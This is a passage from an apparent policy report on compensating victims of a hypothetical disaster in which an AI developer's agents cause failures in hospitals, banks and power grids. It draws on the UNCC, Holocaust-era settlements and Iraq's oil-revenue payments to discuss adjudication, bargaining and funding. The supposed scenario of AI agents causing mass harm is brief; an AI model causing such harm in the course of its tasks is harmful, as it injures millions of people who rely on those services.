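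The 10 million people in the example case, who lost an average of $3,000 each, need a quick decision far more than a fully argued one. A decision after fifteen years would be almost worthless to a family that had borrowed money to replace three weeks' income. Adjudication is easiest to justify for the few questions on which all the claims depend.

### Dividing the work

A commission could put those questions to a small bench of arbitrators and leave the remaining work to administrators. In the example case, the bench would hear evidence and decide whether the agents caused the failures in hospitals, banks and power grids, when the disruption began and ended in each country, and whether a customer that ignored security warnings should recover less. The administrators would have to apply the bench's answers. The developer could appoint a third of the bench and the harmed countries another third,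 and those members would choose the rest.

Hearings on common questions could be thorough without costing much per claimant. Spread over 10 million claims, $50 million in hearing costs would be about $5 a claim. An error in deciding these questions would be serious, however, because administrators would repeat it in thousands or millions of decisions.

The largest claims could also go to arbitrators. If they heard the claims of all 60 governments and the 1,000 businesses with the biggest losses, ten chambers working at the old tribunal's pace would need about five years. If an assessor spent three working days on each of the remaining 99,000 businesses, 270 assessors could finish in five years, which is close to the UNCC's peak staff of more than 300. Small individual claims would need separate mass processing.

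The bench would have to decide the common questions first, which risks delay. The Iran–United States tribunal took seven years to interpret one paragraph about a bank account. A similar delay would keep every claimant in 60 countries waiting. The bench's founding treaty or statute should therefore set a deadline, perhaps the UNCC's outer limit of eighteen months for each question. It could also allow small advance payments while the bench is sitting.

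A harder problem is that claimants would win or lose together. Short's defeat did not stop Yeager from winning, because each had his own case. If the bench decided that outside attackers had caused the failures and the developer was not responsible, all 10.1 million claims could fail. Claimants would reasonably want the developer to accept some minimum payment before they agreed to such a hearing. The developer might accept in exchange for a cap on its liability, and the bench would then set the total between those two figures.

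## When the respondents are companies: Holocaust-era and forced-labour programmes

Between 1998 and 2000, Swiss banks, German manufacturers and European insurers agreed to pay fixed sums to compensate people for wrongs of the Nazi period. In return, they wanted protection from further lawsuits, or "legal peace", as the negotiators called it.

### Why the companies agreed to pay

Holocaust survivors and their relatives began suing Swiss banks in American courts in 1996, alleging that the banks had concealed victims' deposits and laundered Nazi loot. In 1998 former forced labourers filed many suits against German companies. These were class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. They relied on the Alien Tort Claims Act, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over violations of international law.

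The forced labourers' chances of winning were uncertain. German courts had turned such claims down for decades, sometimes because a three-year time limit had expired and sometimes because judges saw no contract between a forced labourer and the company. Saathoff, Gerlant and colleagues (2017) explain in *The German Compensation Program for Forced Labor* that American courts were harder to predict, and that the lawsuits hurt the companies long before any judgment. Legal fees mounted, and large newspaper advertisements called on Americans to boycott German products. American politicians threatened the Swiss banks with sanctions.

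The companies could not easily give up their American business. When German firms announced a compensation fund in February 1999, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder said it was meant "to remove the basis of the campaign being led against German industry", the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported.

The German and American governments each appointed an envoy to negotiate the details. Israel, five central and eastern European countries, victims' associations and the class-action lawyers also took part. The American government's role was unusual because, unlike the claimants, it could offer to ask judges to dismiss the lawsuits against the companies.

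### The Swiss banks settlement

UBS and Credit Suisse agreed in August 1998 to pay $1.25 billion. The Swiss Banks Holocaust Settlement's *Overview of Litigation and Settlement* lists the groups that could benefit: owners of bank accounts, slave labourers, refugees Switzerland had turned away or mistreated, and people whose looted property might have passed through Switzerland. The parties left the division of the money to the court. Judah Gribetz, a lawyer the judge appointed for the task, reserved up to $800 million for account owners and their heirs, because an unpaid deposit is an ordinary contractual debt.

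Missing records made those debts hard to prove. Auditors for a committee led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found that 6.8 million accounts had been open in Switzerland between 1933 and 1945. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *In Re* (2010), the banks had destroyed all records of almost 2.8 million of them. The auditors examined about 300,000 of the others and eventually identified 36,000 that had probably or possibly belonged to victims. Volcker's committee recommended a database of all accounts with surviving records for deciding claims, but the Swiss banking regulator refused.

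The Claims Resolution Tribunal in Zurich decided the account claims under the court's supervision. For each award, it set out how the claimant was related to the account owner, what had happened to the owner in the Holocaust and what had become of the account. The bank's files often did not show who had received the money, so in certain circumstances the tribunal presumed that neither the owner nor the heirs had been paid unless there was evidence that they had. It called this an "adverse inference". The presumption applied, for example, if the account had closed after 20 January 1939 or after the Nazis occupied the owner's country, according to The Forward's *Swiss Bank Claimants Deserve Better*.

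The presumption came from spoliation, the legal principle that a court may assume destroyed evidence would have hurt the party that destroyed it. UBS and Credit Suisse accepted the settlement, though Swissinfo's *Swiss banks approve $1.25 billion Holocaust settlement* reported that they denied destroying documents to avoid paying.

Many claims failed even under the relaxed rules. After the tribunal had worked for more than six years, Schulman, Davis and Brochstein, lawyers at a New York legal-aid group, complained that it had paid only about 10 per cent of claimants and denied more than 24,000 claims. They also accused it of withdrawing presumptions retroactively and without notice, and said that over 45 per cent of the account owners' money remained undistributed. The tribunal continued to make awards, and account owners and their heirs eventually received nearly $720 million, or 90 per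 cent of the maximum. These later awards largely answer the complaint about undistributed money, but not the complaint that the tribunal changed the rules after people had relied on them.

The court went much further for most slave labourers. They had a claim only if the profits of their work had passed through Swiss banks, which no survivor could have shown. Historical research found that virtually every major user of slave labour had used Swiss banks, so the court presumed that link for all of these claimants. It set payments at $1,450 each, and more than 198,000 people received them. By 2020 the settlement had paid nearly $1.29 billion to over 458,000 people, slightly more than the banks had put in.

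### The German foundation

The German programme was larger. In July 2000 the German government and German industry each agreed to pay DM 5 billion into a new foundation called "Remembrance, Responsibility and Future" (EVZ, from its German initials). The total was about DM 10 billion (about €5.2 billion). Victims' representatives had wanted to base the fund's size on the number of survivors and the severity of their suffering, but the companies insisted on a fixed amount that they thought they could raise. The negotiators then divided that amount.

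The foundation's law set maximum awards by type of forced labour:

- People who had worked in concentration camps, ghettos or similar places could receive up to DM 15,000 (€7,670).
- People whom the Nazis had deported to work in industry could receive up to DM 5,000 (€2,560).
- An "opening clause" let the organizations running the programme add other groups, such as farm workers, if they had enough money. Poland paid deported farm workers about €1,125.

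The awards did not depend on how long someone had worked, because few survivors could have proved it. Claimants without documents could rely on a credible statement.

Seven partner organizations found the claimants, decided their claims, heard appeals and made the payments. Five served particular countries in central and eastern Europe. The Jewish Claims Conference dealt with Jewish claimants elsewhere, and the International Organization for Migration (IOM) with everyone else. Before releasing money, the foundation's staff reassessed a random sample of about 1 per cent of the claims without first seeing the partner's decisions.

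| Partner organization | Final allocation (€ million) | Recipients | Allocation per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1,011 | 483,287 | €2,090 |
| Ukraine | 883 | 471,167 | €1,870 |
| Russia | 444 | 252,543 | €1,760 |
| Jewish Claims Conference | 1,197 | 158,097 | €7,570 |
| Belarus | 355 | 129,485 | €2,740 |
| IOM | 431 | 88,784 | €4,850 |
| Czech Republic | 217 | 75,769 | €2,860 |

The allocations come from Saathoff and colleagues and include the partners' running costs, so the average award was a little lower. The Jewish Claims Conference had a high average because it concentrated its money on people who had worked in camps and ghettos. But some differences had nothing to do with suffering, because each partner had a fixed budget based on early estimates of how many survivors it would find, and partners with money to spare could accept more groups. People with the same history could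 receive different amounts depending on the country they lived in, and some received nothing. A commission that divides its fund among 60 governments before counting the claims would risk the same result.

The EVZ Foundation says it paid €4.4 billion to 1.66 million people, or about €2,650 each on average. It made the first payments in June 2001 and the last in 2007.

### Raising industry's half

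Seventeen large companies founded the industry initiative. They asked some 200,000 others to contribute, including firms that nobody had sued and firms that had not existed in the Nazi period. These companies had little financial reason to pay, because the promised legal protection covered every German company whether or not it contributed, as well as foreign firms in which a German shareholder held at least 25 per cent.

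By early 2001 companies had put up only about DM 3.6 billion, according to Eurofound, and industry's spokesman blamed medium-sized firms in particular. Newspapers printed lists of companies that had used forced labour but had not contributed. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the trade union IG Metall published its own list of about 140 firms. Industry's negotiators had insisted on spending part of the fund on education and remembrance, arguing that younger companies would not contribute otherwise. That part came to €358 million.

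Appeals to conscience brought in many contributors, but a few large companies with a lot to lose paid most of the money. About 6,500 companies eventually took part, and 4 per cent of them, roughly 260, provided 94 per cent of the total. The 17 founders alone paid about 60 per cent and had to guarantee any shortfall. Under the EVZ Foundation's law, German insurers' payments to a separate insurance programme also counted towards industry's DM 5 billion, which reduced what the other companies had to contribute.

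The companies contributed without admitting legal liability. The agreement between the two governments, as published by the German insurers' association GDV, refers to the "moral responsibility of German business". The chemical company BASF, which paid around €70 million, uses similar wording in *Foundation "Remembrance, Responsibility and Future"*. This wording let a company with no wartime history contribute without implying wrongdoing. It also meant that survivors had no legal right to an award, and courts later rejected lawsuits from people whose claims had failed.

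The government paid half partly because of the state's own role in forced labour. According to Germany's federal archive, the Bundesarchiv, state bodies and SS-owned companies had played a major part in some of the worst of it, and the United States and German industry pressed the government to take a large share.

### The insurance commission

Many victims had bought life insurance that European companies never paid out. In November 1998 six European insurers, American insurance regulators, Jewish organizations and Israel set up the International Commission on Holocaust Era Insurance Claims (ICHEIC). The American regulators had leverage because they license insurers to do business in their states. The Congressional Research Service's *Holocaust-Era Insurance Claims* (2019) reports that by March 2007 ICHEIC had offered about $306 million to 48,263 claimants, an average of about $6,300 each.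 The commission allocated another $169 million to welfare for survivors and to Holocaust education.

The insurers held the policy records, and they usually searched their own files and made the first decision on a claim. Claimants could appeal, but someone whose parents' papers had disappeared in the war often depended on the company that owed the money to find the policy. Critics wanted the companies to publish full lists of policyholders. In 1999 California passed a law that required insurers operating there to disclose the policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose their licences. The US Supreme Court struck it down five to four in 2003 because it interfered with the president's foreign policy, which favoured voluntary settlement through ICHEIC.

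Lawrence Eagleburger, the former US secretary of state who chaired ICHEIC, defended it as largely successful and noted that it was free for claimants. It resolved more than 90,000 claims with 75 insurers. But ICHEIC's own results support the critics on one point, in that over half the money was paid either on policies that the commission's archival research had located or through separate humanitarian procedures, according to its *Letter from the Chairman* (2007) and closing summary. Many claimants would probably have received nothing if they had had to identify their policies themselves.

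### How much legal peace the companies got

Several measures protected the German companies from further lawsuits. Claimants had to waive further claims, but the waiver took effect only on payment, so people whose applications failed kept their claims. The American government promised to tell courts that dismissing any related lawsuit would serve US foreign policy. President Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the German Negotiations To Compensate Victims*, spoke of "enduring and all-encompassing legal peace".

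But American judges did not have to follow the government's advice. A treaty could have obliged them to dismiss the cases, but it would have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. One judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit until the foundation had all its money, while the companies refused to pay until the lawsuits were dismissed. The founders' guarantee was supposed to end the deadlock, but the judge still refused, and an appeals court had to intervene. Saathoff and colleagues say that this delayed the first payments from January to June 2001, which mattered to claimants in their eighties.

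The Swiss banks obtained a release covering all claims related to the Holocaust, the Second World War and its aftermath. More than 25 years later, they are still arguing about what it covers. An investigation that Credit Suisse commissioned in 2020 found 890 accounts with potential Nazi links, Carrier Management (2026) reported. UBS, which bought Credit Suisse in 2023, asked the judge to confirm that the settlement ruled out new claims. The judge declined in April 2026 because no actual lawsuit was before him, according to Swissinfo. Two days later, UBS said it would not give the investigators a set of privileged documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Won't Release 1990s-Era Files for Nazi Accounts Probe* (2026).

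That episode shows a drawback of settling before the facts are known. A company that doubts a settlement protects it from further claims has a reason to keep its files closed, but a release broad enough to remove that doubt also covers wrongs that nobody has discovered. UBS maintains that the banks paid for such a release, and that most of the $1.25 billion was for moral and unknown claims.

### Objections to the programmes

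The figures support critics who objected to the delay. The Nazis forced about 26 million people to work in Germany and the territories it controlled, and the foundation's 1.66 million recipients equalled about 6 per cent of that number. Most of the others had died. The foundation paid heirs only if the victim had been alive on 16 February 1999, the day industry announced its initiative. Victims' associations supported this limit because including all heirs would have drastically reduced the payments to survivors. The fixed date also prevented the companies from saving money by dragging out the negotiations.

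DW's *Germany* (2026), published 25 years after the first payments, also reports the complaint that the awards were too small. The usual reply is that no sum could make up for slavery and that recognition mattered as much as money. But the programme did little to recognise claimants personally. President Johannes Rau had publicly asked for forgiveness in December 1999, yet the foundation sent IOM's claimants their cheques without an apology, which Saathoff and colleagues call a missed opportunity.

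The exclusions are harder to defend. Former prisoners of war could not claim on that basis, however brutally the Germans had treated them, because the negotiators feared opening a debate about the forced labour of German prisoners. Germany created a scheme for former prisoners of war in 2015, when few were still alive. About 100,000 Italian soldiers whom Germany had denied prisoner-of-war status during the war applied to the foundation. It registered their claims, then rejected them after the German finance ministry decided that they had been prisoners of war after all. Roma whom the Nazis had forcibly sterilized could not claim under the heading of medical experiments, because officials classed sterilization as a treatment.

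Lawyers' fees also caused resentment, since a lawyer could receive far more than any survivor. The foundation paid the lawyers from a €102 million budget that also covered its administration, so the fees took at most about 2 per cent of the €5.2 billion. That share is low for American class actions, where courts often award lawyers a fifth or more of a settlement. The fund also might not have existed without the lawsuits.

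### Bargaining with an AI developer

The threat of losing a valuable market could also put pressure on an AI developer. In the example case, the 60 harmed countries could threaten to ban its products or suspend its licences until it agreed to a settlement. But the Swiss and German companies were foreign, and the American government had no industry of its own to protect from the claims. If the developer is American, its home government may side with it, and the pressure would have to come from other large markets such as the European Union or India. A long boycott could also reduce the compensation, because three-fifths of the developer's $50 billion would come from annual payments over ten years, which it could make only if it still had customers.

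If the developer's home government matched the $50 billion, claimants would receive 50 cents on the dollar instead of 25. Germany had a clear reason to contribute because its wartime institutions had used forced labour. An AI developer's home state would have a weaker reason unless it had approved the agents, used them itself or ignored warnings about them. It might still contribute in order to protect an important industry, which was one of Schröder's motives.

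Like the banks and insurers, the developer would hold much of the evidence, including records of what its agents did and of the warnings its staff received. The harmed countries should ask for an independent audit before agreeing to release any claims. A commission could also adopt the Zurich tribunal's approach and presume that missing records would have supported the claimant. It would be fairer to apply that presumption only to records the developer deleted after it knew of the failures, since companies routinely delete data for privacy and cost reasons.

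The Holocaust-era cases are a poor guide to how much to pay because they were settled so long after the events. By then most victims had died, many legal claims had expired, and German industry had had half a century to become rich again. The survivors had little choice but to accept modest, largely symbolic awards. In the example case, nearly all 10 million individual claimants would be alive, with recent losses and bills to pay, and their right to sue would be worth much more than the survivors' claims were. But the developer might be close to bankruptcy within weeks of the disaster.

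The US Supreme Court has since narrowed the Alien Tort Claims Act so far that the suits against German companies could not go ahead today. Foreign victims could still sue an American developer under ordinary negligence law, but American judges can dismiss such cases if they think another country's courts are more suitable. A developer that expected dismissal would have less reason to pay for legal peace.

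## Taking payment from a state: Iraq's oil revenue and the limits of ability to pay

Unlike the banks and manufacturers that settled Holocaust-era claims, Iraq could not bargain over how much to pay, because the Security Council took a percentage of its oil revenue. Iraq eventually paid the $52.4 billion that the UNCC awarded, far more than any other mass-claims commission has collected. But the last payment came 25 years after the first oil sales, and few other states depend so heavily on one export.

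### How the Secretary-General reached 30 per cent

In Resolution 687 the Security Council asked the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, to work out what percentage of Iraq's oil revenue should go to compensation, taking into account "the requirements of the people of Iraq", the country's capacity to pay, its foreign debts and the needs of its economy.

In *Lettre datée du 30 mai 1991, adressée au Président*, Pérez de Cuéllar (1991) estimated that Iraq would have 30 per cent of its oil export earnings, or $6.3 billion a year, left for compensation. Under the production quota that OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, had agreed for Iraq in July 1990, the country could export about 2.85 million barrels a day after domestic use, a level it hoped to regain in 1993. At $20.04 a barrel, those exports would earn about $21 billion a year. He expected civilian imports to take 48 per cent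 of this (about $10 billion) and debt payments 22 per cent (about $4.6 billion).

The Government of Iraq's *Lettre datée du 7 juin 1991, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1991) disputed most of these figures. Its best argument was that Iraq could not afford to pay anything for at least two years. Iraq expected to earn only about $13 billion from oil in 1991 and 1992 together, while Pérez de Cuéllar's own estimate of civilian imports, $8 billion a year, came to $16 billion for the two years. It asked for five years without deductions. Pérez de Cuéllar's calculation had no separate allowance for war damage, and Iraq also wanted $7 billion to repair water systems, power networks, roads and other infrastructure, and $3.5 billion for its damaged oil industry.

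The United States thought 30 per cent was too low and, according to MEES's *De Cuellar Wants Iraq to Pay 30% of Oil Revenues for Compensation* (1991), proposed taking half. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Reparations for Kuwait* (1991) reported that American officials also wanted the option of taking more if oil prices rose sharply. Kuwait put its losses at $60 billion and wanted the money within ten years, which Pérez de Cuéllar's $6.3 billion a year would have just about achieved.

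The UN Security Council's *Resolution 705 (1991)* capped Iraq's payments at 30 per cent of its oil revenue in August 1991. The UNCC's Governing Council could have set a lower rate. Gaffey records that the question was on its agenda at every session from October 1991, but the rate stayed at 30 per cent until December 2000.

If the forecast had been right, Iraq would have paid $6.3 billion a year and covered the $52.4 billion in just over eight years. Payments starting in 1993 would have ended in about 2001, before the commission finished deciding claims.

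### Five years without oil exports

A 30 per cent share of Iraq's oil revenue raised no money while Iraq exported no oil under UN rules. The Security Council had banned trade with Iraq in August 1990, and the ban remained in force after the war. In Resolutions 706 and 712, adopted in August and September 1991, the Council offered to let Iraq sell a limited amount of oil to pay for food, medicine and compensation.

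Iraq declined to sell oil on the Council's terms. GAO's *United Nations* (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the Council wanted UN agents to review contracts at Iraq's oil ministry, which Iraq would not accept. The Council could ban other countries from buying Iraqi oil, but it had no practical way to make Iraq sell any.

In the meantime the commission relied on UN advances, voluntary contributions and Iraqi oil proceeds that various governments had frozen. Kuwait, the largest claimant, helped to finance the commission that would later pay it. Its government's *Letter dated 13 May 1993 from the Permanent Representative of Kuwait* (1993) offered $20 million towards the Compensation Fund and other UN costs.

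Conditions in Iraq grew worse, and by 1995 the average Iraqi was eating about 1,275 calories a day, against a standard requirement of 2,100. That April, the Security Council created the oil-for-food programme through Resolution 986. Iraq and the UN took another year to agree on the details, and the UN conceded the main point by letting Iraq negotiate its own contracts. Iraq exported the first oil under the programme on 15 December 1996, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *In Brief* (2003).

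Each sale went through the following steps:

1. Iraq's state oil company agreed a contract with a buyer.
2. The Security Council's sanctions committee approved the contract and the price, on the advice of independent oil experts.
3. After the oil had shipped, the buyer paid the full price into an escrow account that the UN controlled.
4. The UN divided the money. Until December 2000, the Compensation Fund received 30 per cent and humanitarian relief 66 per cent, and most of the rest covered UN costs.

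The Compensation Fund therefore got its share before the Iraqi government had access to the money. Iran's security account had that protection only for the first $1 billion.

### Sanctions, relief and compensation

The compensation payments were separate from the sanctions, though people often confuse the two or blame the payments for the hunger in Iraq during the 1990s. The sanctions banned trade, and the Security Council kept them in place mainly to make Iraq give up its weapons programmes. Oil-for-food was an exception that let Iraq buy civilian goods. The Compensation Fund, which paid the UNCC's awards, was meant to outlast both. Wooldridge and Elias, who worked for the UNCC, point out that the Governing Council had made plans in 1991 to keep collecting after sanctions ended. The UNCC objected to GAO covering it in the same report as oil-for-food because it feared that programme's corruption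 scandal would taint its own reputation.

The distinction clears the commission of blame for the worst shortages, since Iraq had sold no oil for compensation before December 1996. It is less convincing for later years, when compensation and relief came out of the same account. At first Iraq could sell only $2 billion of oil every six months. At that level, about $2.6 billion a year went to relief, a third of the $8 billion that Pérez de Cuéllar had thought the country needed for civilian imports. The Compensation Fund still received its full 30 per cent, or $1.2 billion. Pérez de Cuéllar had justified that rate by a forecast of $21 billion in exports, but the Council kept applying it even when it allowed Iraq to earn less than a fifth of that amount.

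The Council raised the limit on oil sales to about $5.3 billion every six months in 1998 and abolished it in December 1999. A year later it cut the share of revenue that went to compensation to 25 per cent and gave the difference to relief. The food ration rose from about 1,200 calories a day in 1996 to about 2,200 in 2002, so Iraqis benefited from the programme even while it was paying for compensation.

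Iraq also collected money outside the escrow account. The *Report on Programme Manipulation*, from the Independent Inquiry Committee chaired by Paul Volcker, found that Iraq had sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies through the oil-for-food programme. Iraq had also collected $229 million in secret surcharges from oil buyers and more than $1.5 billion in kickbacks from suppliers of humanitarian goods. Smuggling was a bigger problem. Oil left by pipeline to Syria, by truck to Jordan and Turkey, and by ship through the Persian Gulf, where a naval force intercepted only about a quarter of it.

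GAO estimated Iraq's total illicit income at $7.4 billion to $12.8 billion. At a share of 25 to 30 per cent, the Compensation Fund would have received roughly $2 billion to $4 billion of that. That loss is serious but small compared with the $6.3 billion a year that Pérez de Cuéllar had expected the fund to receive, and that it did not get while Iraq refused to export oil.

### Why 5 per cent raised as much as 30

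After the United States and its allies overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, the Security Council lifted the trade sanctions and cut the compensation rate to 5 per cent. It made that rate binding on every future Iraqi government unless a recognized government and the Governing Council agreed to change it.

| Period | Share of oil revenue | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| August 1991 to December 1996 | Up to 30% | Iraq refused to export on the UN's terms |
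| December 1996 to December 2000 | 30% | Oil-for-food began |
| December 2000 to May 2003 | 25% | More money for relief |
| May 2003 to December 2014 | 5% | Sanctions ended |
| December 2014 to end of 2017 | Nothing | War against Islamic State |
| 2018 | 0.5% | Payments restarted |
| 2019 | 1.5% | Planned increase |
| 2020 to January 2022 | 3% | Planned increase, until Iraq had paid in full |

At 5 per cent of the $21 billion a year forecast in 1991, the awards would have taken 50 years to pay, but oil exports and prices rose far above that forecast. GAO reports that the commission had paid $20.3 billion by late January 2006, or about $2.2 billion a year since the first oil sale, mostly from rates of 25 and 30 per cent. The United Nations' *Implementation of paragraph 6 of resolution 1956 (2010)* (2020) gives a total of $49.6 billion by the end of April 2020. By these figures, Iraq's economic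 recovery kept payments after January 2006 at an average of about $2.1 billion a year, even though the rate never exceeded 5 per cent and Iraq made no deposits for three years.

Taking a percentage also spread the risk of falling oil prices between Iraq and the claimants. Monthly deposits averaged $144.8 million in early 2020, then dropped to $54.8 million in May as the pandemic reduced the oil price. Because Iraq owed 3 per cent of its oil revenue, the drop delayed the expected final payment from 2021 to 2022 without putting Iraq in default. A fixed monthly sum would have forced Iraq to renegotiate or cut public spending during the pandemic.

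Some observers had not expected Iraq to pay in full. Whitaker (2000), in *Damage claims spiral into the realm of the futile*, warned that there would be no sure way to collect the money once sanctions ended, and noted that Germany had never fully paid its reparations after the First World War. At the time, pending claims could have brought the total to $284 billion. The panels eventually approved less than a fifth of that amount, which made the debt much easier to pay. The Security Council also kept its binding powers over Iraq until the debt was settled, and successive Iraqi governments wanted those powers lifted. When Iraq asked to suspend payments in 2014, Kuwait supported the request.

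The delay reduced the value of the claimants' awards because the commission paid no interest. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a dollar received in 2022 was worth about half as much as one received in 2000.

### The law on reparations a state cannot afford

As a general rule of international law, a state must make full reparation for the harm its wrongful acts cause, whether it is rich or poor. The International Law Commission proposed an exception in its 1996 draft articles on state responsibility, which provided that reparation must never result in "depriving the population of a State of its own means of subsistence". It took the idea from the two main UN human-rights treaties of 1966, which say that no people may be deprived of its means of subsistence. Critics feared that governments would use the exception to avoid paying, and the final articles of 2001 left it out.

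In 2009, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission considered whether to limit its awards so that neither state would become unable to meet its people's basic needs. Its arbitrators had spent eight years on claims from the two countries' border war, and had found that Eritrea started the war unlawfully. Both governments were asking for billions of dollars, and both countries were among the poorest in the world. The commission left open whether human-rights law required it to limit the awards, but the Mail & Guardian's *Panel gives Ethiopia, Eritrea damages over war* (2009) reported that it took both countries' poverty into account.

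The awards were small for a war that killed tens of thousands of people. Ethiopia's awards totaled $174 million, including $45 million for the suffering and lost income of people the war displaced. Eritrea's totaled about $163.5 million, including about $2 million for its nationals. If the two countries had offset these sums, Eritrea would have owed about $10.5 million. Eritrea accepted the result, but Ethiopia's foreign ministry called the difference "a very small amount given the gravity of the crime of aggression", according to the Sudan Tribune.

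Ethiopia had earlier proposed a way to help victims without bankrupting anyone. Instead of awarding damages, the commission would set up a mechanism to attract more relief and development money from international donors, according to the American Society of International Law's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*. Countries that had done nothing wrong would have borne the cost, but the victims might have received something. Giorgetti notes that nobody had arranged a source of funds for the awards, which remain unpaid.

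Eritrea and Ethiopia did not pay even the modest awards against them. Iraq paid awards about 150 times as large because of the escrow account and the threat of continued UN supervision.

On 9 February 2022, four weeks after Iraq's last payment, the International Court of Justice also avoided deciding whether a state's poverty could ever reduce what it owes. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had asked for more than $11 billion from Uganda, whose army had occupied part of its territory between 1998 and 2003. The court awarded $325 million, less than 1 per cent of Uganda's annual economic output, in five annual instalments of $65 million. It did not need to settle the question because it was satisfied that Uganda could afford this.

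Much of the gap between $11 billion and $325 million came from weak evidence about deaths and damage, and the same may be true of the Eritrean and Ethiopian awards. But when judges choose a round sum without deciding whether ability to pay matters, victims cannot tell how much of the reduction, if any, was due to the respondent's finances rather than weak evidence. The UNCC's method was more transparent because its panels valued each loss without regard to Iraq's finances, and the Security Council separately limited how much Iraq had to pay each year.

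### Who should bear the loss

One argument for a limit is that most of the people who pay for reparations had no say in the wrongful act. Another is that states cannot go bankrupt. When a company fails, a court divides what is left and the remaining debts usually go unpaid. No equivalent procedure exists for a state, so its citizens can owe an unpayable sum for generations. Martins Paparinskis, an international lawyer, argued for an exception in *A Case Against Crippling Compensation in International Law of State Responsibility* (2020).

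The main objection is that when a commission reduces an award, the victims bear the loss instead, and they had even less to do with the wrongful act than the people the limit protects. The victims may also be poorer. Iraq was a middle-income country before the war, while many of the people who fled Kuwait were migrant workers from South Asia. Sri Lankans alone received $321 million for having to leave.

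Reducing the annual payments is easier to justify than reducing the total, because it protects the population during the worst years and the victims can still be paid when the country recovers. But the Iraqi case shows that a flat percentage is a crude way to do this. If the Security Council had instead taken half of all oil revenue above $8 billion a year, it would have raised $6.5 billion at the forecast level of exports, slightly more than the flat 30 per cent. It would have raised nothing when oil-for-food began and Iraq could sell $4 billion of oil a year.

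Such a formula would have made migrant workers wait several more years for their first awards, which were paid from money the Compensation Fund collected in the late 1990s. Iraq could also have kept its official exports just below $8 billion and smuggled the rest. Other governments, if willing, could have advanced the money for the workers' awards and had Iraq repay them later.

### Whether Iraqis paid for a dictator's war

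Saddam Hussein decided to invade Kuwait, but Iraqis who could not vote him out of office paid the compensation through the oil revenue that financed their public services. By 2022, most Iraqis had been born after the invasion.

International law treats the state as the debtor even when its government changes. Otherwise, a state could escape its debts by replacing its leaders. Whitaker reports that Western governments also argued that letting Saddam Hussein off would encourage other military adventurers. That argument is weak, because compensation does little to deter a dictator who expects his successors to pay it.

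How unfair the payments were depends on who received them. The commission had paid the regular claims in categories A and C in full by September 2000, while Saddam Hussein was still in power. Nearly all of those claimants were ordinary people who would otherwise have had to absorb the loss themselves. In January 2006 Iraq still owed $32.2 billion, over 60 per cent of all the awards. GAO reports that the creditors were companies, governments and international organizations. Kuwait's government and companies held 89 per cent by value of the awards in the categories for these creditors. Iraqis who had survived a dictatorship, an invasion and a civil war were therefore paying Kuwait, a country several times richer than their own.

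Iraq's other creditors were more generous than Kuwait. When Pérez de Cuéllar calculated the ceiling in 1991, he deducted debt payments first, which in effect put lenders ahead of war victims. Lenders later gave up much of what Iraq owed them. The United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2008) welcomed a decision by the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, to cancel another $7.8 billion. Kuwait could have made a similar concession on its largest claims without taking anything from the migrant workers, but it agreed only to wait for payment.

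Kuwait was entitled to refuse, because retreating Iraqi forces had set fire to about 700 of its oil wells. Even so, a future commission could treat late payments to rich governments and companies differently from payments to individuals. For example, it could cancel part of what the respondent still owes those governments and companies if the government responsible for the harm had fallen and the new one had cooperated for a set number of years.

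### Whether an AI host state has anything like oil

Oil suited the Compensation Fund because it provided nearly all of Iraq's export income, so a share of oil revenue was a share of the country's whole capacity to pay. Inspectors could also measure the oil as it left by pipeline or tanker, and its price was public. Only 248 buyers were authorized, and any that paid Iraq outside the escrow account risked breaking UN sanctions. After 2003 the money still passed through a designated account, and an Iraqi committee of financial experts supervised it.

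The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, have nothing comparable to Iraq's oil revenue. Both have large, varied economies in which AI services are a small part of exports. A developer may have millions of customers, serve them from data centres in several countries, and book the revenue through subsidiaries elsewhere. AI services cannot be measured at a port as oil can, and even oil was hard to police. A naval force looking for tankers missed three-quarters of the oil smuggled through the Persian Gulf.

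No one could impose similar sanctions on the United States or China either, because each can veto them in the Security Council and most countries depend on trade with both. The nearest equivalent to Iraq's oil money may be China's foreign-currency reserves of more than $3 trillion, much of it held in other countries' bonds and banks. Other governments could freeze those assets, as they froze Russia's in 2022, but international law strongly protects a central bank's property from seizure, and China could retaliate against companies from the countries that froze its assets.

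The limit on crushing reparations would hardly matter for either country. In the example case, the developer's payments leave $150 billion of approved losses uncovered. Spread over ten years, that is $15 billion a year, or about 0.2 per cent of annual United States federal spending. The difficulty would be establishing that the home state was liable and persuading it to pay.

By contrast, a small host state with an annual output of $50 billion would owe three years' output if it were liable for the same $150 billion. A commission would then need to limit annual payments, probably with a threshold to protect basic public services. Most victims would wait decades for their money unless other countries lent it in advance.

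Since nobody could easily force a powerful host state to pay, the most realistic substitute for oil revenue is income that the state pledges before any accident, such as a levy on AI companies. The companies could pay an independent trustee directly, so a later government would have to break an existing arrangement to stop the payments. It could still do so, much as Iran stopped topping up its security account, but the victims would keep whatever the trustee had already collected.

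## Where the money for an AI claims fund could come from

The developer in the example case can pay only a quarter of the $200 billion in approved losses. The other $150 billion would have to come from insurers, investors, other AI companies or governments. Most of them would have to commit the money before the disaster, because insurers don't sell coverage for losses that have already happened.

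### What the leading developers have

Anthropic has disclosed a lot about its finances because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), but the company may not have received all of it because existing shareholders had also planned to sell.

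EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. The $81 billion is what Anthropic would earn in a year if its sales stayed at their October level. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to Sacra. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but judging by the third-quarter figure, most of this probably came from accounting charges rather than cash spending.

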